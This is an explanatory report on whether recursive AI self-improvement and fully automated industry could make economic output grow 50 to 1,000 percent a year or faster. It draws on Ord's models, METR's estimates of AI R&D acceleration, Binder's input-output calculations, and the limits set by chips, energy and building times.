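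Growth that keeps accelerating but stays finite, such as double-exponential growth, looks like a rare exception in models that treat progress as continuous. Ord argues that it becomes the default once each loop of improvement takes time. It then occurs whenever the improvement per loop grows more than in proportion to the current level, unless the loops also shorten towards zero fast enough to produce a singularity.

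Growth without a singularity could still include doubling within weeks. If an AI system squared its capability once a year, starting from 2, it would double 32 times in the sixth year, or once every 11 days on average. But large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every generation of AI took three months, each would have to be about 90 times as good as the last to average one doubling every two weeks. Companies can shorten this cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go.

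Ord considers a minimum generation time likely. In that case, progress would start at the exponential pace set by human researchers and speed up as AI takes over more of the work and each generation gets shorter. Once generations can shorten no further, progress would settle into a faster exponential, then level off as the software approaches some limit. The growth rate would therefore rise only during the changeover from human to machine speed, and how far it rises would depend on the minimum generation time and the gain per generation.

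A similar argument lies behind the proof by Li and colleagues that a fixed delay rules out a singularity. In their model, research effort depends on software as it was some time ago, because new systems take time to deploy. With a fixed delay $D$,

$$\dot A(t) = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\bigl(k\,A(t-D)\bigr)^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. During any period of length $D$, the research effort depends entirely on software that already existed when the period began. That effort is finite, so software quality is finite at the end of the period, and the same argument applies to the next period and to every one after that. This holds however large $r$ is.

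With $r$ at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that has doubled 20 times by some date will have doubled 40 times about half a year later. Early on, however, a lag of a few months can more than double the wait for faster growth. In numerical solutions that start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, two-week doublings arrive after three to four years with the delay, depending on assumptions about progress before the start, and in under a year and a half without it. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

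### How far has AI sped up AI research?

AI systems already do a large part of this work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures measure how much work AI does and cannot be converted directly into a rate of progress.

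METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress by examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees over eleven weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

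In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica notes that different ways of analysing the test scores yield anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers.

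Even a reliable estimate that AI doubles the pace of research would not show that $r$ is above 1. If AI assistance doubled the pace once and then stopped improving, progress would continue at the higher speed. The loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to produce the next one at least as quickly, without more staff or computing power.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to test this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI benchmarks. It calculates that for acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, the gain has been about 9 percent a point. The paper finds that this gain has been rising, however, and does not rule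 out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. A later assessment by METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

According to Ord's theorem, whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how the loop behaves at every future level of capability, so returns measured over a short period cannot show whether it will. For instance, if the monthly growth rate rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, growth would be super-exponential, but continuing that pattern would never produce a singularity.

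### From better software to more output

All these estimates concern software, and an economy can have rapidly improving software without growing much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The research loop requires only that AI get better at finding improvements to AI. A system could become extremely good at that while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

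Such a gap is plausible because much recent AI progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which suits mathematics and programming. AI research is similar, since a system can try a change to its training and quickly see whether the result improves. Biology relies more on slow and expensive experiments. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current designs excel in fields with no clear way to score an answer.

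The choice of measure can exaggerate the change further. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. As the system approaches perfect reliability, that time goes to infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100 percent. Going from 99 to 100 percent may be worth a lot or very little to a firm, but the value is finite.

Hanson's 2001 growth model gives a rough idea of how cheaper computing raises output while people keep their present jobs. The model gives computers a weight of only 2 percent in production. If computing prices halved every ten weeks instead of every two years, long-run growth would rise from 4.3 to about 17 percent a year. That would still be well short of the 30 percent threshold, and it assumes that prices keep falling at that pace and that firms keep finding uses for the extra computing.

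Much larger effects require AI to take over the work itself, and then physical equipment starts to matter. Better software would make the digital workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's model cheaper, reducing the investment needed for explosive growth. But if every digital worker also needed a $100,000 robot body, free computing would lower the required investment only from 83 to 75 percent of output.

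## What mechanism could make an economy grow 50 to 1000 percent a year?

The main mechanism researchers propose for growth of 50 to 1,000 percent a year is a physical loop in which machines build more machines, and the factories and power stations those machines need, without human labour. The loop has to be physical because even perfect software could not supply the factories, power stations and robot bodies that most production needs.

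Hanson's post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* describes the loop. Factories usually double physical capital within a few weeks to a few months, while a worker takes about two decades to raise and train. If machines could replace almost all factory workers, the economy would behave like the $AK$ model, and Hanson thinks it could plausibly double every month or so.

Feedback loops are easy to think of. For example, denser cities produce more inventions, and some inventions allow taller buildings, which make cities denser. Hanson counts only about five jumps to much faster growth since life began, so nearly all feedback loops must have much smaller effects. He doubts the intelligence explosion for the same reason. He singles out factory labour because standard growth theory already predicts a jump of roughly the right size once machines replace workers.

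The monthly figure is less certain. A factory that produces equipment worth as much as the factory itself within weeks still buys steel, electricity and parts, so its suppliers' equipment has to double too.

### Counting the suppliers

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, calculated how long the whole chain takes in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which a set of industries can grow if they reinvest everything they make.

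An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. It makes only steel and machines, and robots do all the work for free. Making $1 of machines a year takes $0.50 of steel and $0.80 of machines already in place. Making $1 of steel a year takes $1.20 of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the economy makes $m$ dollars of machines a year and uses steel only for that, it needs a stock of machines worth

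$$K = 0.8m + 1.2 \times 0.5m = 1.4m$$

The new machines have to replace the worn ones and enlarge the stock at a rate $g$, so $m = (0.1 + g)K$, which gives

$$g = \frac{1}{1.4} - 0.1 \approx 0.61$$

The economy grows at a continuous rate of 61 percent a year, which compounds to about 85 percent annually. At that rate it doubles every thirteen or fourteen months. The machine makers alone could pay back their own equipment in 0.8 years, but including the steelworks raises the payback time to 1.4 years.

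The same technology can also produce slow growth. Suppose the economy has $13.6 billion of machines and uses them to make $10 billion of steel and $2 billion of machines a year, with most of the steel going into cars and refrigerators for consumers. Of the new machines, $1.36 billion replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by only 4.7 percent. To reach 61 percent, the same $13.6 billion of machines would have to make $9.7 billion of machines and $4.9 billion of steel.

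With many industries, the condition becomes

$$x = (U + W + gC)\,x$$

where $x$ lists each industry's output. For every dollar of output, $U$ gives the materials and services an industry uses up, $W$ the worn equipment it must replace each year, and $C$ the stock of equipment it needs. Only one value of $g$ allows every industry to have positive output, and that is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. Binder solved the equation for 398 US industries, using tables from 2017.

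### Robots, longer hours and more machinery

Binder added two industries to the tables, robots and computing, to replace human workers. He assumed that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, doing the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, that is about $260,000 of work a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. For mental work, he assumed that $10^{15}$ operations a second match a human brain, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu also use. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, could then replace about 130 workers who together earn around $9 million a year.

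Machines need no sleep, and many plants work one or two shifts, so the same equipment could also produce far more if it ran day and night. Binder used a government survey in which manufacturers estimate how much they could produce in an emergency, with round-the-clock staffing but normal stops for maintenance. He also calculated an upper limit with no stops.

The mix of industries then has to change, as in the two-industry economy. Machinery makers' share of output would rise from 1.1 to 17 percent, metal producers' from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction's from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent of output.

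Finally, Binder subtracted the costs of poorer mines, building delays and consumption. Compounded over a full year, his rates give the following growth:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Present hours | Day and night, with stops | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 84 percent | 134 percent | 297 percent |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 75 percent | 120 percent | 253 percent |
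| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 67 percent | 101 percent | 232 percent |
| Delays of 6 months for buildings and 1 month for equipment | 57 percent | 80 percent | 159 percent |
| People consume part of the output | 26 percent | 38 percent | 77 percent |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. If it reinvested everything, it would double every 9 to 14 months.

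Hanson's faster figure fits machinery better than the economy as a whole. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an automated machine-tool industry would need about a month to make as many machine tools as it and its suppliers use. Steel mills would need less than three weeks to replace the steel tied up in making steel. But an economy needs all its industries at once, along with their buildings and power supply, and their combined growth rate is much lower than that of any single industry.

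### Why the result is higher than 24 percent

In the earlier $AK$ example, an economy that reinvested everything grew at a continuous rate of 24 percent. That example counted the whole capital stock, which was worth 3.5 years of output. But most of the roughly $50 trillion of US fixed assets is in sectors such as housing, shops, offices and health care, and machines can build more machines without more houses. Binder's rate of 61 percent for free labour at present working hours corresponds to capital worth about 1.5 years of output, assuming 5 percent depreciation. Longer working hours raise the rate further.

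Results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 countries, including the United States. He set aside Britain, whose capital figures looked unreliable, and Ireland, where profit shifting by multinational companies inflates measured output. Results for the rest ranged from 48 percent a year for Germany to 97 percent for France.

Saving affects growth more than the choice of country does. In the last row of the table, growth with maintenance stops falls below 50 percent a year, but that result depends on one set of assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption. With the preferences Hanson assumed in 1998, people would reinvest nearly everything, and growth in the middle column would be about 75 percent instead of 38. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an article on artificial general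 intelligence (AI able to do the work people do), estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, growing 52 percent a year. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest more than half, because those that did not would soon fall behind.

Binder's own results show that more expensive robots and chips would slow growth substantially. If robot bodies cost $300,000 and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, growth allowing for maintenance stops would fall from 120 to 58 percent a year before the other deductions. The same article nevertheless argues that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

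### Starting from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled how the United States could reach that mix, with the output of each of 71 industries limited by its equipment. In the model, a planner chooses what to build, while people go on consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest essential industry to grow, because it is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of equipment, so Binder uses it as a measure of the economy's size.

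Energy output doubles in 2.4 years if plants run day and night, there are no building delays, and the economy reinvests as much as possible. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If the economy reinvests only 30 percent and new equipment takes a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Tearing down shops and offices for parts saves a few months at most, since most existing buildings are either in use or of little value to industry.

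In the middle case, energy output grows by an average of 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. An economy could therefore automate every job on a single day and still spend several years below the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

Investing much less at the start would delay the change by relatively little. In a simpler version of the model, investors put part of today's output into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 percent of GDP a year, about what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1 percent a year, it still takes only about twelve, because the sector's own growth soon outweighs what investors add.

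### Could AI raise output before the robots arrive?

Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest that a different boost could come first, from AI directing human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how manual workers might wear cameras and microphones while an AI advises them moment by moment and coordinates whole projects. They estimate that this could double what each worker produces, and that better organisation could triple the output of firms. Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would increase output twelvefold, which they round to ten. If a tenfold increase took five years, output would grow by an average of 58 percent a year.

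That total is probably too high. More and better workers would still share the same machines, and in the textbook production formula four times as much effective labour raises output only 2.5-fold. Binder's estimate of the gain from better organisation is also far lower than a tripling. He finds that US manufacturing plants near the top of their industry produce about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of such differences come from things AI could supply, such as better management, so closing that part of the gap would add about 12 percent. Using that figure lowers the total from twelvefold to less than fivefold, even before allowing for the shared machines. The gain would also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

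In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and Davidson and Hadshar expect robots and their factories to double about once a year. One of their two estimates uses US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 17 months. They expect night work and better management to shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

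Davidson and Hadshar's other method, which they trust less than the first, starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. To keep doubling at that speed, the robots would also have to build new factories within weeks, so they lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

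Davidson and Hadshar's result agrees with Binder's but is not independent of it, since they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they expect early doublings to take "a few years". In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of them said that the analysis assumes full reinvestment, and that doublings would take five times as long if people kept reinvesting only 20 percent of output.

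### Chips

Advanced chips may be harder to produce in much larger quantities than steel or machinery. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, describes what slows chip production. A leading-edge factory takes two to four years to build. It needs scanners that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they arrive 12 to 18 months after the order. A wafer can then take months to go through thousands of steps. To raise the share of chips that work, engineers have to run real wafers, study the defects and try again. This has usually taken one to two years, and AI could speed up the analysis but not the wafer runs.

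Even with capable robots, the engineer expects AI that does all office work at ten times human speed to raise the growth of leading-edge capacity from 14 percent a year to only 17 or 18 percent over two to three years. The post calls this figure a guess.

Binder, posting as djbinder, replied to the same objection on a forum. He argued that chips are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, and that such an economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. He admitted that he had not looked into the issue in detail.

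By a rough calculation, the disagreement could matter if replacing a worker takes much more computing than Binder's central estimate. At that estimate, replacing all 165 million US workers would take about 1.3 million servers, drawing 15 gigawatts. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that making each gigawatt of new AI chips a year occupies about 3.5 scanners, and that 300 scanners are in use. Making the chips for those servers would occupy about 53 scanners for a year. If each worker took ten times as much computing, it would occupy about 530, more than are in use. Either case is possible, because the estimates of the brain's computing power that Binder relies on span a factor of ten thousand.

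ASML ships about 70 chipmaking scanners a year and may ship a little over 100 by 2030, according to Kandek. At that pace, the number in use would double in about four years, roughly as long as energy output takes to double in Binder's transition. Doubling the number of scanners again within a year would require six times ASML's planned output for 2030. Chips are a bigger obstacle to the later doublings than to the first, unless robots can work with less advanced chips.

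### Mines and building times

Metal ores should slow growth very little. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of equipment means mining about as much again. Binder estimates that this would force miners to use ore with 0.37 percent copper, down from about 0.5 percent today, and would raise the equipment needed per tonne by 40 percent. Because mining is a small part of the economy, poorer ores of all metals together would take only about two percentage points off the continuous growth rate.

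Oil is a bigger problem, because the remaining oil could build little more than one further copy of today's capital stock. There is far more coal, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, growth with maintenance stops would fall from 120 percent a year to 65 percent with nuclear plants, or 57 percent with solar panels and four hours of batteries. These figures use projected 2030 costs and are before any building delays. In his later article, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one in this case, which means growth of at most about 59 percent a year, near the bottom of the 50 to 1,000 percent range. The table's allowance for mining and fossil fuels is therefore optimistic if the economy gives up fossil fuels completely.

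Building times matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose a unit of capital produces $A$ units of new capital a year, but each takes a time $\tau$ to come into use. Growth then satisfies

$$g = A\,e^{-g\tau}$$

because the equipment starting work today came from the smaller economy of a time $\tau$ ago. With a delay of half a year and $A$ equal to 1, the economy doubles every 12 months. Doubling $A$ cuts this to 7 months, and making capital ten times as productive cuts it only to 3.

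Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build them in three to six months. The average delay between material arriving and the factory opening would be about half the building time, since much of the material arrives late in the project. If the average delay for buildings were two years, growth would be about 63 percent a year instead of 120, allowing for maintenance stops, even if equipment arrived immediately.

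### Robots that do not yet exist

All these estimates assume robots that can do any job in a factory or on a building site. Binder argues that the obstacle has been control, not hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. He thinks an AI that could do every kind of remote work could also control such machines. AI-controlled robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

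Maintaining a chip factory is much harder. The Samsung engineer points out that fitting the wrong seal can cause enormous losses, and expects months of testing before any factory let robots do this work. The engineer also thinks ordinary research is very unlikely to produce humanoid robots within ten years.

Producing enough robots could also take longer than Binder's model suggests. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. The model reaches 20 million robots about four years after full automation, which would require the number to double roughly every six months. Binder compares this with established kinds of robot, whose numbers doubled every 10 to 16 months. New products often grow faster at first, and the robots in the model need not all be humanoid, but a slower start would delay the growth that follows.

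Binder's calculation gives the growth that an automated economy could reach, without estimating how likely that growth is. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but contain "very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees. He describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen, and accepts that they may be right. His results make it hard to argue that a lack of equipment would limit an economy with fully capable robots to growth of only a few percent a year. They don't establish when such robots will arrive, or whether people would want that much output and allow its production.

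### Where existing technology stops

The estimate of annual doubling assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows any method that industry uses now or has used since 1947. Without human workers, firms would not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the economy for almost all its life.

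Older production methods help a robot economy grow because they used more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment may suit such an economy better than a modern mill with five workers and much more equipment. If labour had been free, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's.

| Changes to production methods | Growth a year | Doubling time |
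|---|---|---|
| No offices or services for staff | 141 percent | 9.5 months |
| The same, with older methods for goods that are easiest to compare | 206 percent | 7.4 months |
| No offices, better-run plants, shorter-lived equipment, more robot labour | 260 to 310 percent | 6 to 6.5 months |
| No offices, better-run plants, shorter-lived equipment, older methods for all comparable goods | 440 to 530 percent | 4.5 to 5 months |

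These figures assume that plants run day and night except for maintenance, that robots build as fast as the best projects so far, and that the economy reinvests everything. They do not account for poorer mines. The higher figures are also less reliable because Binder set the limits on how cheaply firms could build short-lived equipment using estimates by the AI model Claude, which were not based on measurements. The 206 percent figure has firmer support because it is based on a comparison of old and new methods by tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours of electricity.

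Binder's central range for growth with existing and past technology is 170 to 640 percent a year, with a doubling time of four to eight months. If the economy reinvested only half its output, growth would be roughly 65 to 170 percent. Growth of 1,000 percent a year, which means doubling every three and a half months, exceeds the central range even with full reinvestment.

Faster growth would require better technology, which could come from experience in making robots. Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves from other industries to estimate that the number of robots would have to double one to five times to halve the cost of making them and double their growth rate. An economy that began by doubling every year would then reach 1,000 percent annual growth after the number of robots had doubled roughly two to nine times, if power stations and factories became cheaper to build as quickly as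 robots did.

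## Could production double every few weeks?

Doubling every two weeks instead of every year means growing 26 times as fast. Binder estimates that production could double roughly yearly using existing methods. With older methods and shorter-lived equipment, his central range for the doubling time is still four to eight months. Doubling within weeks would require new technology, starting with the power supply.

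### Why energy is the tightest constraint

A power system's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. As with capital in general, the doubling time is at least about 0.69 times the payback time, so an economy that doubles every two weeks needs a power system with a payback time of about 20 days or less.

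Binder calculated payback times from the same US tables he used for growth rates. He assumed that robots do all the work, plants run day and night, and firms need no offices. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to make as much of the industry's product as goes into duplicating that equipment, including what suppliers use.

| Industry | Payback time, present energy sources | Payback time, all-electric with solar power |
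|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Doubling time of the whole economy* | *7 months* | *17 months* |

Energy has the longest payback time in both cases. The whole economy grows much more slowly than any single row suggests, because all the industries have to expand together. Even if energy were free, the economy in the first column would take five and a half months to double.

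With solar power, the payback time alone rules out doubling in less than 13 months. One commenter on Forethought's essay about the industrial explosion called this a hard limit, citing a review that put the payback time of solar panels at one to four years. Another replied that physics doesn't require it to take that long, since duckweed, a small floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double in a couple of days.

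### A power system that could copy itself in days

Today's panels take so long to pay back largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors, far longer than a fast-growing economy would need. Binder designed a solar power system, with help from the AI model Claude, in which every part lasts one year.

We could shorten the payback time by using less energy per kilogram of material or by using less material. Thermodynamics limits the first option, because separating a metal from the oxygen in its ore takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the process, about 29 megajoules per kilogram for aluminium. The best iron and aluminium plants are already within a factor of about two of the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. For copper, the chemistry needs no outside energy because the sulphur in the ore releases energy, but miners have to crush about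 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Most of the saving therefore comes from using less material. Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and staple down. It contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. The film would turn about 25 percent of sunlight into electricity and deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre after allowing for night, dust and heat. Making it takes about 4 megajoules per square metre, and it would generate that much energy in 28 hours.

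The rest of the system takes far more energy to build than the film. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system needs about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it, and nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and lines. With 3,000 kilometres of lines it needs 28 days, which is too slow for two-week doubling. Batteries take a lot of energy to make because the chemical bonds that store their energy also determine how much energy is needed to make them. Binder chose iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They still take 3.8 megajoules to build for every megajoule they can deliver. If every material could be made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the 10 days would fall to 3.4.

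The factories that make all this take energy to build too. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 trillion joules to build and turns out metal that embodies 62 trillion joules a year, so it must run for 16 days before its output embodies as much energy as the cell. Spread over decades, the cell's own energy hardly counts. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average cell is only 20 days old, and counting it adds about 80 percent to the energy cost of the aluminium. Binder made this calculation for 36 processes. The continuous growth rate $g$ then has to satisfy

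$$S g^2 + P_0\,g = 1$$

where $P_0$ is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. To get $S$, he multiplied each process's share of those 10.4 days by the time its plant must run to match its own energy cost, and added up the results to get 154. Solving for $g$ gives growth of 5.4 percent a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

Delays lengthen this further. If the economy doubles every two weeks, energy used two weeks before a panel starts work counts double, because the economy was half as large then. Refining copper takes about a week, and a field of solar panels finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Most of the plants would take two to three weeks to build. The hottest furnaces would take up to five weeks, because heating them too quickly cracks their linings.

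| What the calculation includes, for a 1,000 km grid with storage | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the grid | 7 days |
| The same, plus energy to build the factories | 13 days |
| The same, plus time to process materials and build factories | 16 days |
| Factories with as much equipment as today's, no delays | 32 days |

Delays in transport and handling would lengthen these times. Even with twelve days lost at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays below about a month in all four designs Binder tried, two of which have no storage.

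The payback time of about 10 days is fairly solid because it depends on many ordinary materials, so an error in one would not change it much. The building times are less certain because they are Claude's estimates, with no comparable project to check them against. They also matter a lot when the economy is growing this fast. If a plant took six months to build, robots would have to start it when the economy was 8,000 times smaller than the one the plant would serve. According to a commenter on the Forethought essay, mines today take about 2.6 years to build and bring into production, not counting exploration and permits.

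The design also depends on unproven parts. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet produced on a large scale, and one battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while the design requires a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite layers need, would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use. An economy doubling every two weeks would grow from today's level to that point in about five weeks. Seawater could supply more iodine, and panels without caesium should be possible, but someone would have to develop both in advance.

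### What living things show

Organisms are the only existing systems that copy themselves completely within weeks, and several researchers treat them as evidence that machines could do the same. One of them, the independent researcher Carl Shulman, argues in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*) that even fruit flies contain what an automated economy would need: small bodies that can move and handle things, and a nervous system that computes.

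| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Source of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing cyanobacteria and microalgae | 2 to 12 hours | Sunlight |
| Duckweed | About 2 days | Sunlight |
| Fruit flies | 1 to 3 days | Food |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Food |

The fastest fruit-fly figure comes from a simple calculation in Forethought's essay. A fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, which is between six and seven doublings.

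A fly population doubles in about a day, although each generation takes a week, because each female has so many young. Factories with a long generation time, in Ord's sense, could also double quickly if each built many others. A factory system that took eight weeks to build its successors would have to build enough of them to multiply its capacity sixteenfold to keep doubling every two weeks.

Larger organisms generally reproduce more slowly, partly because of geometry. A cell ten times as wide has a thousand times the material to copy but only a hundred times the surface through which to absorb food. A rat is about 100,000 times as long as a bacterium. If surface were the only constraint, the rat would take decades to double even if the bacterium took two hours. Rats actually take about six weeks, because lungs, guts and blood vessels give them far more surface than their skin alone. Large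 machines could similarly use pipes and conveyors to bring in materials faster.

The plants and algae are better evidence than the animals. Cyanobacteria and duckweed collect their own energy and build themselves from simple chemicals, so they show that physics allows a solar-powered system to double in days. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already grown, and a power system for machines has no such supply. But algae cannot generate electricity, send energy over long distances or form large, rigid structures. Self-copying also isn't enough for a machine economy, which has to make tools, vehicles and chips as well.

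That need for variety led Davidson and Hadshar to look at animals with brains. Bacteria multiply fast but may be too simple to build complex machines. Fly populations can double within days, and flies have brains, though nobody can program a fly to carry out arbitrary tasks. Davidson and Hadshar use rats as a more cautious comparison.

They first presented days or weeks as an upper limit on how fast robots could double. A commenter objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, so biology should give a lower limit on the maximum speed. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong but said the true limit could be higher or lower, because machines might outdo evolution, or flies might be too limited to rebuild an economy. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports the commenter,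 arguing that organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency. Photosynthesis, for example, captures at most about 5 percent of the energy in sunlight. Other processes may have less room for improvement, since cells seem to copy genetic information using close to the minimum energy that physics allows.

Another commenter proposed combining the speed of small organisms with the strength of large ones. A thousand engineered creatures the size of fruit flies, doubling every two days, would reach a billion tonnes in 100 days. They would then merge, by a process like metamorphosis, into ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each. Davidson knew of no example of metamorphosis joining millions of animals into one, and asked how such creatures would take instructions. Food would also be a problem, because the population would have to gain half a billion tonnes in its last two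 days and could not grow faster than the crops that fed it.

### Nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar call the final stage of their industrial explosion nanotechnology, meaning machines that work at the scale of atoms and can build almost any structure that physics allows. The idea follows from the geometry of cells, since smaller machines can take in more material for their weight and so copy themselves faster. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill partly about the case for weekly doubling, instead uses the term "atomically precise manufacturing" for this stage.

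Their appendix estimates how fast the number of robots could double before energy supply limits growth. It starts with fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and a doubling time of one year. If each robot used 100 watts, like a human body, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion of them, a billion times the starting number. Based on learning curves in other industries, they assume that the number of robots must grow between tenfold and 100,000-fold to cut the doubling time tenfold.

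| Increase in robots needed to cut doubling time tenfold | Doubling time at the limit |
|---|---|
| 100,000 times | A few days |
| 1,000 times | A few hours |
| 10 times | Less than a second |

No robot could build another in under a second, so at least the last case extends the learning curve far beyond its useful range. In the slowest case, robots would not double within two weeks until there were about 1.2 trillion of them, using about six times as much energy as the world does today. They would reach the limit after between six and seven more doublings.

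The calculation also relies heavily on starting with almost no robots, which leaves room for 30 doublings. The economy's other equipment already exists in large quantities, and world energy use could double only about nine times before reaching the same 5 percent of sunlight. If the doubling time for the whole stock of equipment halved with every three doublings, as in the middle case, nine doublings would cut it from a year to about six and a half weeks. In the slowest case, it would still be about three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their estimate leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, and that any of these could hold robots back if it improved more slowly.

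Deliberate research could improve technology faster than production experience does. A commenter argued that superintelligent AI would need fewer doublings to halve costs, because it would learn more from each robot. Davidson expected a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, the economy would start doubling monthly at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, then continue along the same curve.

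Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face the same physical limits on batteries and cables as ordinary equipment, so Binder expects the doubling time to remain in weeks. Doubling in several days would be conceivable only if the nanotechnology used sunlight where it fell and did all its work locally, because the thickness of the solar panels would then be the main limit. Binder's calculation does not address whether anyone can design such machines.

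### How long could such growth last?

The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and Earth intercepts nearly 200,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rises in step with output, it would match that sunlight after about 13 doublings of the economy.

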